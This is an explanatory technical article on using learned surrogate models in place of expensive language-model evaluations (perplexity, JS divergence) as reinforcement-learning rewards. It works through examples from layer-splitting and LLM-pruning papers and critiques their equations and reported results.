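# Learned surrogate models as reward signals in place of costly language-model evaluation

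## What is being replaced, and why is it expensive?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, using a numerical score, called the reward, for each decision. In a video game, the reward takes almost no computation because the game already keeps score. In some newer applications, the score comes from a large language model, a neural network with billions of parameters that predicts text. An engineer who wants to shrink such a model or split it across two machines has to run it on a test text after each change to measure how much quality was lost. Someone training a program to write summaries may use a large language model to grade each one. When training requires thousands of these scores, producing them can take up most of the computing time.

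A learned surrogate reduces the expense. The designer runs the large model a limited number of times, records the inputs and results, and trains a much smaller model to predict the result from the input. The small model's predictions then serve as the reward. The idea is older than language models. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, describe the usual method for slow computer simulations, which is to run the simulation at a chosen set of inputs, fit a regression to the outputs, and use it to predict the output at other inputs.

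### States, actions and rewards

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, defines the basic terms. The agent is the learning program. At each step it faces a state, a description of the situation, and takes an action chosen by a rule called the policy. The action leads to a new state and a reward. The agent aims for a high return, which is the total reward over time.

Suppose an engineer wants to make a language model cheaper to run by removing some of its layers, the processing stages through which a text passes in turn. The state is the number of layers removed so far, starting at zero. There are three steps, and at each one the agent either removes another layer or leaves the model alone. It then receives one point for every layer removed so far, minus the rise in the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error defined below. The numbers here are invented:

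| Layers removed | Rise in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a policy that removes two layers and then stops has a return of 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 3.37. A policy that removes a layer at every step has a return of 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.81 × 1.0, or 1.34. The discount factor also determines roughly how far ahead the agent has to look. This effective horizon is usually written as 1/(1 − γ), as in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), which gives 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

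Stopping at two layers is the best policy in this example, so the policy that keeps removing layers has a regret of about 2.03, the difference between the two returns. *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines regret the same way, as the expected return of the optimal policy minus that of the policy in question. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the policy is compared with the best one in some stated class. For instance, an agent that can remove layers only in order should not incur regret for failing to remove them in a better pattern.

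### PPO, and a clash of names

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is a common algorithm for learning a policy. It alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy in several passes over that experience. A clipping rule removes the incentive to raise or lower an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, in one round.

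PPO maximizes a "surrogate objective", a stand-in for the expected return that is computed from rewards the agent has already received. This objective is unrelated to a learned surrogate model, and every PPO run uses it, even when the designer measures each reward directly. Recent work keeps the term, for example *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). Both senses can appear in one paper. *Adaptive Layer Splitting for Wireless LLM Inference in Edge Computing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a "reward surrogate model" and uses its predictions in PPO's "clipped surrogate objective".

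To say how far an update has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over all actions a, and the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. If a policy starts out choosing between two actions with equal probability and ends up choosing the first one 90 percent of the time, its divergence from the starting point is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. By comparison, the first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plot for a simulated hopping robot produced a divergence of about 0.02. Small updates can accumulate, and the total distance from the starting policy matters when a surrogate supplies the reward, because a policy that has moved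 far may choose inputs quite unlike the surrogate's training data.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how much probability the model gave to the tokens that did come next. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(w_k | w₁, …, w_{k−1}) )

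where the sum runs over the positions k from 1 to N. In words, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better.

Suppose a model assigns the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an equivalent formula that is easier to work out by hand, in which the perplexity is the N-th root of the inverse of the product of the probabilities. Here the product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as one that assigns equal probability to four tokens. If removing a layer lowers the last probability from 1/4 to 1/64, the product becomes 1/4,096 and the perplexity doubles to 8, although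 the other three predictions have not changed.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the chapter advises comparing only models with the same tokenizer. This matters less when every candidate is an altered copy of one model, as in the layer example.

### Where the cost comes from

This arithmetic is fast, but getting the probabilities takes far more computation because each one depends on the whole language model. A forward pass, one run of the model over some text, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with seven billion parameters and a test text of 100,000 tokens, a single perplexity figure takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A small neural network with 10,000 parameters needs about 20,000 operations to predict the same figure, or about 70 billion times fewer.

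Measuring perplexity carefully takes even more computation. Models can process only a limited length of text at a time, so Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* recommends sliding a window along the text to give each prediction plenty of preceding context. Moving the window one token at a time requires a separate forward pass for every token.

Reinforcement learning multiplies the evaluation time because it takes many steps. Murphy notes that methods which learn a policy or a value estimate directly may need very many interactions to find a good policy. Schulman and colleagues ran a million steps on each of seven simulated robot tasks, chosen because they required little computation. In the layer-splitting work of Chen and colleagues, 24,000 steps with measured perplexity took more than 24 days, or about a minute and a half per step. At that pace, a million steps would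 take about 1,000 days.

Taking the measurements in advance is also hard, because the policy determines which inputs come up as it learns. The layer example is an exception because it has only four states, so the engineer could measure four perplexities, store them in a table and never run the model again. A surrogate is worth considering when the possible inputs are too many to list or include continuous quantities, such as the noise on a radio link, and when results for some inputs predict results for others well.

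### The true evaluator and the surrogate

The true evaluator is the expensive procedure whose result the designer wants to use as the reward. It may be a perplexity measurement or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. An evaluation record consists of one input and its measured result. The surrogate is a less expensive model that the designer trains on these records to predict the true evaluator's result.

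Often only one part of the reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate. The true reward is −(f(x) + λ·c(x)), where f(x) is the perplexity under configuration x, c(x) is the computing load, and λ is the weight the designer gives to the load. The surrogate replaces only f(x) with a prediction f̂(x), so the surrogate reward is −(f̂(x) + λ·c(x)) and the load term stays exact. Because the surrogate predicts perplexity rather than the finished reward, the designer can change λ without collecting new records or retraining the surrogate.

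Many true evaluators give slightly different results on repeated runs, for instance because a simulated radio channel drops different packets each time. Ghasemloo and colleagues write such a result as a fixed response plus noise that averages to zero, and the traditional surrogate predicts only the fixed response. That is enough for a reward like the one above, where perplexity enters as a plain sum, because the agent maximizes an expected total and the noise averages out. It is not enough when the reward has a threshold, such as a penalty whenever perplexity exceeds 10. A configuration that averages 9.9 may exceed the limit on nearly half of its runs, but a surrogate that predicts 9.9 would never trigger the penalty.

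An engineer can also save computation by shortening the measurement, for example by computing perplexity on a tenth of the texts or sliding the window in bigger jumps. This is easy to confuse with using a surrogate, but the language model still runs, so the computation still grows with the model's size. Shortening the measurement can also change the result. Hugging Face tested GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model that reads 1,024 tokens at a time, on the WikiText-2 test set. Perplexity was 19.44 with windows that did not overlap and 16.44 with jumps of 512 tokens, which take about twice as many passes. Because the same model produced both results, the window setting is part of the true evaluator, and a designer has to keep it fixed across all evaluation records.

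A shortened measurement still runs the model itself, so if removing a layer causes unforeseen breakage, even a short test text will probably reveal it. A surrogate receives only a description of the configuration and can miss any effect that was absent from the records it was trained on.

A reward surrogate also predicts much less than a model of the environment does. In model-based reinforcement learning, as Murphy defines it, the program learns both the reward function and the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is after each action. Ghasemloo and colleagues use this fuller kind of surrogate. Their network generates the waiting times, abandoned calls and remaining work for each half-hour in a simulated call center, and the agent can train inside the generated sequence. Errors there can compound, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. With a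 surrogate that predicts only the reward, the next state still comes from the real system or from an exact rule. In the layer example, removing a layer always raises the count by one, even if the predicted perplexity is wrong. Errors in perplexity instead do harm through the policy that the agent learns from them.

### Two gaps

Two different errors can separate the surrogate's prediction from what the designer ultimately wants. The first is the difference between the surrogate f̂(x) and the metric f(x). Suppose that in the layer example the surrogate is exact for zero, one and two removed layers, but predicts a rise of 1.0 for three removed layers where the true rise is 4.0. The surrogate reward for the third removal is then 2.0 instead of −1.0. Removing a layer at every step now looks best, with a surrogate return of 3.77, so the agent learns that policy, whose true return is 1.34. This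 one wrong prediction causes the whole regret of 2.03, and more evaluation records for three removed layers would have prevented it.

The second is the gap between the metric and the goal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and *Large Language Models* treats accuracy at tasks such as answering questions or translating as something to measure separately. If the test text contains little arithmetic, removing two layers from a model might raise its perplexity by only half a point and still make it noticeably worse at arithmetic. For an LLM judge, the gap is between its verdict and the opinion of the people who will read the text. In Murphy's example from outside language modeling, a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This can happen even though the reward is exactly what the designer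 specified and no surrogate is involved.

More records and a better fit can narrow the gap between surrogate and metric, but not the gap between metric and goal. Even a perfect surrogate for perplexity would reproduce every weakness of perplexity as a goal. Running the true evaluator on the finished policy's choices exposes errors in the surrogate. Checking whether perplexity was the right target requires a different measurement, such as accuracy on the tasks that users care about.

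## How does a surrogate replace perplexity in one complete example?

A phone that cannot run a whole language model can run the first few layers and leave the rest to a nearby server. In *Adaptive layer splitting for wireless large language model inference in edge computing* (2025), Chen, Li and Yu train a policy to decide how many layers run on each side when the radio link between them is unreliable. A small neural network predicts the perplexity used in the policy's reward.

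### The phone, the server and the radio link

The language model is LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers. The phone runs the first p layers and sends the resulting array of numbers, called activations, to an edge server. This is a computer close to the user, such as one at a mobile base station. The server runs the other 32 − p layers and produces the prediction. Every layer outputs an array of the same size, so the phone sends the same amount of data wherever the split falls. But the split affects how much the phone has to compute and how badly errors on the radio link damage the prediction.

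If the phone sends the array y, the server receives

ŷ = h·y + n

where h is the strength of the channel and n is random noise with standard deviation σ. The strength varies from moment to moment, which engineers call fading. When h drops below a threshold, Chen and colleagues count the packet as lost, because sending it again would probably take too long. An earlier version of the paper draws h from a Rayleigh distribution with scale σ_h, which gives a loss probability of 1 − exp(−h_th²/(2σ_h²)) for a threshold h_th. With a scale of 1, a threshold of 0.5 loses about 12 percent of packets and a threshold of 0.8 loses about 27 percent. The final version uses the more general Nakagami-m distribution, whose shape parameter m controls how much the strength varies. Setting m to 1 gives the Rayleigh case, and larger values describe a steadier link.

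Before training any policy, Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of six open models at different splits and under different channel conditions. Perplexity was generally higher when the channel was worse or the split came earlier. Moving layers onto the phone therefore tends to lower perplexity, but it uses more of the phone's computing power and battery.

### State, actions and reward

The state consists of three numbers: the noise intensity σ, the fading shape m and the current split p. An action moves the split by up to u layers in either direction or leaves it where it is. In the earlier version u was 1, so the agent had three actions. The reward is

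r = −(PPL + λ·C)

where PPL is the perplexity at the new split and C is the phone's computing load, weighted by λ as before.

Suppose the split is at layer 6, the agent can move it by two layers, and the load term is 0.25 per layer on the phone. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| New split | Measured perplexity | Predicted perplexity | Load term | True reward | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
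| 4 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 1.0 | −13.1 | −13.0 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 1.5 | −10.6 | −10.5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 2.0 | −9.5 | −9.6 |

The true reward for moving to layer 8 is −(7.5 + 0.25 × 8), or −9.5. The surrogate's prediction changes this to −9.6, and layer 8 is still the best choice. If the weight were 1 per layer instead of 0.25, the surrogate rewards would be −16.0, −15.0 and −15.6, and staying at layer 6 would be best. The best choice therefore depends heavily on the weight λ, whose value Chen and colleagues do not give.

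The formula for the load also looks wrong. In the earlier version, the first layer takes 12·n·d² operations, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the array, but each later layer takes 12·d³. Every layer processes the same n tokens, so the later layers should take about as many operations as the first. LLaMA2-7B has a width of 4,096, so for a text of 20 tokens the formula overstates the operations in each later layer by a factor of about 200. The error may have mattered little in practice, because the load still rises by a fixed amount per layer and a smaller λ would cancel the excess.

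This problem can also be posed without reinforcement learning. The agent's actions don't affect the channel, and Chen and colleagues first write the task as a single choice of the split that minimizes PPL + λ·C under given conditions. With only 32 layers, an engineer could even measure every split over a grid of channel conditions. A later paper, *Splitwise* (Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and colleagues, 2025), does use reinforcement learning to divide language models between edge devices and the cloud as bandwidth changes. *Bayes-Split-Edge* (2025), also later, uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses it to pick the next setting to measure. That model is also a kind of surrogate, but it guides a search directly rather than training a policy.

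### The training procedure

The method of Chen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run LLaMA2-7B with a simulated channel in many different states and record the perplexity each time. Each evaluation record holds σ, m, p and the measured perplexity. They collected 9,718 records, using text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the perplexity from the other three numbers. The network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a plain network in which each layer feeds the next.
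3. Put the network's prediction into the reward formula in place of the measured perplexity.
4. Train the policy with PPO on the new reward.

In the second step, training minimizes the mean squared error, the average of (PPL − predicted PPL)² over the records. In the table above, each prediction is off by 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01. Chen and colleagues use cross-validation to guard against a network that only memorizes its training data. They divide the records into several groups, train on all but one, test on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been used for testing.

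In the fourth step, PPO trains two networks. One is the policy, and the other estimates V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s. PPO combines this estimate with the reward to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. For a single step, the comparison is

δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(current state)

A positive δ means the action did better than expected, so PPO makes it more likely. The full calculation, called the advantage, sums δ over this step and the following ones, multiplying each successive term by another factor of γ·ξ. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and ξ to 0.95, so each term's weight is about 6 percent smaller than the previous one's.

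Each episode lasts five steps, after which the agent starts again from a new state. The discount factor therefore makes little difference, since the fifth reward keeps 96 percent of the weight of the first. The policy updates every 400 steps, so the 24,000 steps of the main experiment contain 4,800 episodes and 60 rounds of updates.

Chen and colleagues also store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it at random, whereas ordinary PPO uses only fresh experience. The buffer gives each batch a mix of channel conditions, but some of the stored actions may come from much older policies, which PPO's clipping rule was not designed to handle.

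### Results

On test data, the surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.00548 and a mean absolute error of 0.050. The square root of the mean squared error is about 0.074, or about 1.5 times the mean absolute error. If the errors followed a bell curve, that ratio would be about 1.25, so some predictions were probably off by much more than the average. These large errors would matter most near the splits that the policy ends up choosing, but we can't tell from the two figures where they occur.

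Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the surrogate over the full range of conditions, with packet loss between 0 and 30 percent and starting splits between layers 1 and 10:

| | Measured perplexity | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at 24,000 steps | 2.9736 | 2.9663 |
| Training time | more than 24 days | 7.7 minutes |
| Memory | 16.3 GB | under 1 GB |

The surrogate run was about 4,500 times faster, not counting the time to collect the 9,718 records. The memory figures are plausible because seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 GB, and the surrogate run does not need to load them.

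The rewards differ by 0.0073, or about a quarter of one percent. This is good evidence that the agent learned something useful from the surrogate, but weaker evidence that the two policies are equally good. The comparison gives only one figure for each method, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if training were repeated with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues also do not specify whether they scored the surrogate-trained policy with measured perplexity or with the surrogate's own predictions. If they used measured perplexity, the small gap is meaningful, because surrogate errors that misled the agent would lower the measured reward. If they used the predictions, those same errors would also hide the loss in reward, and the surrogate's average prediction error of 0.050 could easily account for a gap of 0.0073.

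Two narrower tests paired packet loss of up to 10 percent with starting splits in layers 1 to 5, and packet loss of 10 to 30 percent with starting splits in layers 6 to 10. In both, as in the full range, training with the surrogate closely followed training with measured rewards. PPO clearly beat two other reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on the full range and under heavy packet loss, but all three did about equally well when packet loss was low. Policies trained with either surrogate or measured rewards also earned higher and more consistent rewards than a random policy or an untrained one.

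### Problems in the equations

The reported rewards are positive, which is impossible under the formula. Perplexity is never below 1 and the load is never negative, so the reward can be at most −1. It should be even lower for this model, because Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured a perplexity of 5.13 for LLaMA2-7B on WikiText with no radio link in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. That would make the reward about −5 before subtracting any load.

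Chen and colleagues most likely added a constant to the reward or rescaled it. Neither change would affect which policy is best, because every episode has the same number of steps. They probably did not just report the cost with its sign reversed, since the trained policies scored higher than the random one. But because the scale is unknown, the gap of 0.0073 could correspond to a negligible change in perplexity or a noticeable one. The surrogate's errors are also hard to interpret, because the paper does not give their units. An average error of 0.050 would be about 1 percent of a perplexity of 5, but if the network predicted rescaled values, the error in actual perplexity could be much larger.

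The equation for the advantage also has a sign error. The surrogate reward correctly has a minus sign in front of perplexity and load, but the sign disappears when Chen and colleagues insert the reward into the advantage. In the invented example, the three splits would then score +13.0, +10.5 and +9.6, and the agent would learn to move to layer 4, the worst choice. The same equation shifts the value estimates one step forward. It subtracts the value of the state the action leads to instead of the state in which it was taken, so an action would lose credit for leading to a good state.

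A smaller mismatch is that the true reward uses the perplexity after the split has moved, while the surrogate reward uses the perplexity before the move. Taken literally, this would delay each action's effect on the reward by one step, and the last action in every episode would have no effect on it. The advantage equation, however, uses the state after the move, so the two surrogate equations contradict each other.

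These are probably mistakes in the write-up, not in the program. An agent trained to maximize perplexity would have done worse than a random policy, but this one did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Anyone reproducing the method should still start from the definition of the true reward, replace the measured perplexity with the surrogate's prediction, and leave the rest of PPO unchanged.

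The paper also gives two accounts of when the surrogate is trained. In the pseudocode, PPO starts with measured rewards, and the surrogate's training begins only after a set number of rounds. In the description of the experiment, Chen and colleagues instead collect 9,718 records and train the surrogate on them. The training times support the second account. A measured step took about a minute and a half, so the 7.7-minute run had time for only about five and must have started with a trained surrogate.

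Records collected during training come from the states the early policy visits, and may include few of the splits that a better policy would choose later. A dataset collected in advance can cover the range of states evenly, but the designer has to decide what that range is. Chen and colleagues do not describe how they chose their 9,718 states.

### Does the surrogate help by smoothing the reward?

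Chen and colleagues argue that the surrogate makes learning easier as well as saving time. They write that it reduces the variance of the reward by smoothing it, and that this helps most in high-dimensional action spaces, where a small change in the action could cause a large swing in perplexity. The point about high-dimensional spaces hardly applies to their own problem, in which an action is a single whole number. The claim about variance combines two kinds of variation that have opposite implications for the agent.

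One kind of variation is the random difference between repeated measurements of the same split under the same channel settings. It has nothing to do with the quality of the choice, so removing it helps. A surrogate trained on squared error removes it because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average result for each state.

The other kind of variation is a real difference in average perplexity between two neighboring splits. The agent needs this difference to choose between them, so a surrogate that smooths it away makes the reward less informative.

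For the smoothing claim, Chen and colleagues cite *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), which studied only random noise. Romoff and colleagues argue mathematically that the average of N independent rewards from the same situation has 1/N of the variance of a single reward. To test the idea, they trained a network to predict rewards from those the agent had already received, then trained the agent on the predictions. They ran PPO on four simulated robot tasks with random noise added to the rewards, and compared the result with the better of two standard versions of PPO.

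The predictions helped a great deal when the rewards were noisy. The average improvement rose from 29 percent at a noise level of 0.1 to 176 percent at 0.4, although the average at 0.4 would be about 70 percent without one task. When Romoff and colleagues added no noise, the predictions made performance worse on all four tasks, by 7.6 percent on average. On six Atari games, performance without added noise fell by 8.7 percent on average, though one game improved by 27 percent. Using a learned reward just for smoothing therefore makes sense only if there is enough noise to remove.

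There may have been little noise in the layer-splitting experiment. If each test record was a single noisy measurement, the surrogate's error would include all of the noise, because the surrogate could not predict it. The mean squared error was 0.00548, so the noise would have had a standard deviation of at most about 0.074 on average, in whatever units the surrogate used. Alternatively, each record may already have been an average over many random channel draws, as would happen if every sentence in the test text had its own draw. Averaging would then have removed most of the noise before the surrogate was trained. The rewards also give no sign that the surrogate helped, since the agent trained on measured perplexity scored slightly higher.

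Research on LLaMA2-7B's activations suggests that both kinds of variation could still be large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one set of about 40,000 activations, at most four were this large. Setting the large ones to zero raised the model's perplexity on WikiText from 5.47 to infinity, while setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Owen and colleagues repeated the test with a special marker at the start of the text, as is usual when running the model, and perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977.

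If a lost packet carried these few values and the server filled the gap with zeros, the prediction for that passage could be ruined. Suppose this happened to only 1 percent of a test text. Because perplexity depends on the average log probability, the overall figure would rise only from 5.13 to about 5.53. That rise is still eight times the surrogate's average error, if the error is in units of perplexity, and it would vary from run to run with the number of damaged passages. Swings this large cannot have been common in the test records unless those records were on a different scale. Both groups found that replacing the large activations with their average values left perplexity almost unchanged, so a simpler remedy than smoothing would be for the server to fill in those averages when a packet is lost.

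The same activations could create a real difference between neighboring splits. Sun and colleagues found that they appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. If the model is split after layer 1, the server produces them itself, but if it is split after layer 2, the phone has to send them over the radio link. Perplexity under packet loss could therefore jump from the first split to the second, even though later splits generally do better. Neither group sent activations over a radio link, so the size of such a jump is unknown.

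An MLP could easily miss it. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that neural networks tend to learn overly smooth functions from data arranged in rows and columns, like these evaluation records. In a larger comparison, *MultiTab* (2025), plain MLPs lost the most accuracy when small changes in the input caused large changes in the result. Decision trees can represent sudden jumps, but switching to a tree-based method might not be enough, because XGBoost, a popular one, also did much worse on such data.

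Repeated measurements on a particular model would show whether the surrogate has removed only noise or also real differences between splits. An engineer could hold the channel settings fixed, measure perplexity 50 times at each of the first few splits, and compare the averages with the surrogate's predictions. The spread at each split is noise, which the surrogate should not reproduce. If the averages at layers 1 and 2 differ sharply but the predictions do not, the surrogate has smoothed away a difference that the agent needed to learn.

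## Can a surrogate predict how a pruned model or a prompt will score?

The layer-splitting surrogate needed only three numbers as input. A pruned model, which has had parts removed, can differ from the original in thousands of places, and a prompt is text, so the designer first has to convert either one into something a small model can process. PPF, a pruning system, represents each pruned model as a small grid that marks the remaining parts, and trains a policy on the predicted scores. Prompt-OIRL, an earlier system, converts text into lists of numbers and uses the predicted scores to pick a prompt without training a policy.

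### Deciding how much to prune from each layer

Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights that matter least, but the scattered gaps give little speedup. Structured pruning removes whole channels (rows or columns of a weight matrix) or whole layers, which reduces the computation. Some layers tolerate this better than others, so removing 40 percent of every layer usually does more damage than removing 50 percent of the more tolerant layers and 30 percent of the rest.

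Ma, Cui and Qin (2025), in *Beyond Manually Designed Pruning Policies with Second-Level Performance Prediction*, train an agent to decide how much to prune each layer. Their Predictive Pruning Framework (PPF) is meant for devices whose needs change, so the agent must handle any overall pruning ratio in a range, such as 20 to 40 percent.

The agent does not set each layer's ratio separately. It picks a scaling factor a, between 0 and 0.5, and one of three published formulas for a layer's importance. One formula looks at unusually large values in the layer, another at the statistical shape of its weight matrices, and the third at how similar the layer's output is to its input. PPF then prunes layer i by the ratio

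S_i = S + η·(mean(H) − H_i), where η = 2a / (max(H) − min(H))

Here S is the target ratio and H_i is the importance of layer i. Suppose three layers have importances of 1, 2 and 6, the target is 40 percent, and a is 0.1. The mean importance is 3 and η is 0.04, so the layers lose 48, 44 and 28 percent. The gap between the most and least pruned layers is always 2a, here 20 percentage points. With a = 0.5, the third layer's ratio would be −20 percent, which is impossible, so the share that PPF removes can differ from the target.

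### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To score a pruned model, Ma and colleagues compare its predictions with those of the original model. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is built from the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2,

JS(P‖Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and with base-2 logarithms it always lies between 0 and 1. If a model gives two tokens equal probability before pruning and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 afterward, the divergence is about 0.15.

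The divergence's fixed range makes it easier to predict. One pruned model in the same study had a perplexity of 60,727, and a few values that large would dominate a surrogate's squared-error loss. But the divergence counts every change as damage, even one that corrects a mistake in the original model.

### From a pruning mask to a prediction

The predictor's input is a pruning mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which channels remain. For LLaMA2-7B the full mask measures 7 × 32 × 11,008, for seven weight matrices in each of 32 layers, with up to 11,008 channels per matrix. That is about 2.5 million entries, which is a lot to learn from when there are only 775 evaluation records. Ma and colleagues shrink the mask in three steps:

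1. Keep the four matrices used for attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Drop the three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. This leaves 4 × 32 × 4,096 entries.
2. Keep only the attention output matrix, because everything that attention computes has to pass through it. This leaves 1 × 32 × 4,096.
3. Merge the channels that the pruning method removes together, in groups of 128. This leaves 1 × 32 × 32.

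The final mask has 1,024 entries, one for each attention head (a group of channels that works as a unit) in each layer. It leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which hold about two-thirds of a layer's weights. This can work because the formula sets one ratio for the whole layer, so the attention mask gives a good idea of how much PPF removed from the rest. But if two models differed only in their feed-forward pruning, the surrogate would predict the same score for both. In a comparison of four inputs, the smallest mask gave a lower validation error than the full mask, the attention matrices alone or the feed-forward matrices alone.

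Ma and colleagues treat the mask as an image and process it with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid to find local patterns. Three layers of filters with different spacing cover increasingly wide areas. Other parts of the network give more weight to important locations, summarize regions of different sizes, and measure the overall share of ones. Three ordinary layers then combine these results to predict the divergence. The mask is only partly like an image, because neighboring rows represent neighboring layers of the language model, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so adjacent heads need not have anything in common.

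The mask may also be a more detailed input than the surrogate needs. If the rule for choosing channels within a layer is fixed, the target ratio, the importance formula and the scaling factor determine the whole mask. A small model with those three inputs might predict the divergence just as well, but Ma and colleagues compare only different masks and network designs. The mask would be more useful if someone added a fourth importance formula, because the surrogate could score the resulting masks without a new input, provided they resembled those in its training data.

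The average prediction error on held-out masks was below 0.0011. Ma and colleagues do not say whether this error is absolute or squared. If it is squared, as in the training loss, the typical error in the divergence could be as large as 0.033.

### The agent and its reward

PPF trains its policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits continuous choices such as the scaling factor. Unlike PPO's policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, DDPG's policy network outputs a single action, and the algorithm adds random noise to try alternatives. A second network estimates the return of each action, and training shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

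The state consists only of the target pruning ratio. Each episode covers five ratios, one drawn at random from each fifth of the range, so that the agent trains equally on all parts of it. If the user wants only one ratio, all five are set to it. Training lasts 150 episodes.

The reward is

r = −(predicted JS divergence) / (actual pruning ratio)

Without the division, the agent could raise its reward by choosing a scaling factor that prunes less than the user asked for. Ma and colleagues found that the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the pruning ratio. With the division, pruning 40 percent with a divergence of 0.20 earns the same reward, −0.5, as pruning 30 percent with a divergence of 0.15. As in layer splitting, the surrogate estimates only one part of the reward, here the divergence, because PPF can compute the actual ratio exactly. But dividing by the ratio magnifies the surrogate's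 errors, especially when little is pruned. An error of 0.001 in the divergence changes the reward by 0.002 at 50 percent pruning and by 0.005 at 20 percent.

Ma and colleagues report that the surrogate cut the average evaluation time from 98.02 seconds to 1.52 seconds, a speedup of about 64 times, and that the best reward was 28.07 percent better. A small network should need far less than a second to process a 32 × 32 grid, so pruning the model and computing the mask probably take up most of the remaining time.

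Reinforcement learning is hardly necessary for a single fixed ratio. The agent chooses one of three formulas and a scaling factor, so an engineer could instead try 11 scaling factors with each formula, which would take 33 predictions and less than a minute. Reinforcement learning would be more useful if the agent set the ratio for each of the 32 layers separately.

### How well the pruned models performed

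Ma and colleagues measured the perplexity of the finished models on WikiText-2, so errors in the surrogate cannot make these results look better than they are. LLM-Pruner removes channels, BlockPruner removes attention or feed-forward blocks, and ShortGPT removes entire layers. None of the models received further training after pruning.

| Model and share pruned | PPF | LLM-Pruner | BlockPruner | ShortGPT |
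|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 20% | 9.77 | 10.18 | 11.09 | 227.48 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 40% | 35.86 | 64.32 | 52.77 | 4,216.07 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 50% | 54.84 | 432.48 | 87.05 | 17,725.59 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 20% | 14.86 | 15.29 | 17.77 | 19.60 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 40% | 47.66 | 1,492.33 | 120.18 | 1,152.36 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 50% | 149.78 | 4,223.32 | 984.44 | 60,727.25 |

PPF has the lowest perplexity in every row, but not all of its models are usable. At 50 percent pruning, their perplexities are about 10 and 24 times higher than the original models' 5.47 and 6.23. On PTB, another standard test set, however, PPF did worse than BlockPruner on LLaMA2-7B at 20 percent (47.15 against 38.31) and LLM-Pruner on LLaMA3-8B (27.40 against 24.43).

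Ma and colleagues also tested the models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, on seven question sets. PPF had the best average accuracy in five of the six cases. The exception was LLaMA3-8B with 40 percent removed, where ShortGPT averaged 40.69 percent and PPF 40.45, even though ShortGPT's perplexity was 24 times higher. Other methods also beat PPF on some individual tasks. With 40 percent of LLaMA2-7B removed, PPF scored 51.52 percent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, against 61.83 for BlockPruner. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 46.93 percent, while LLM-Pruner and ShortGPT both scored 54.51. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so PPF's model had little ability left on either task.

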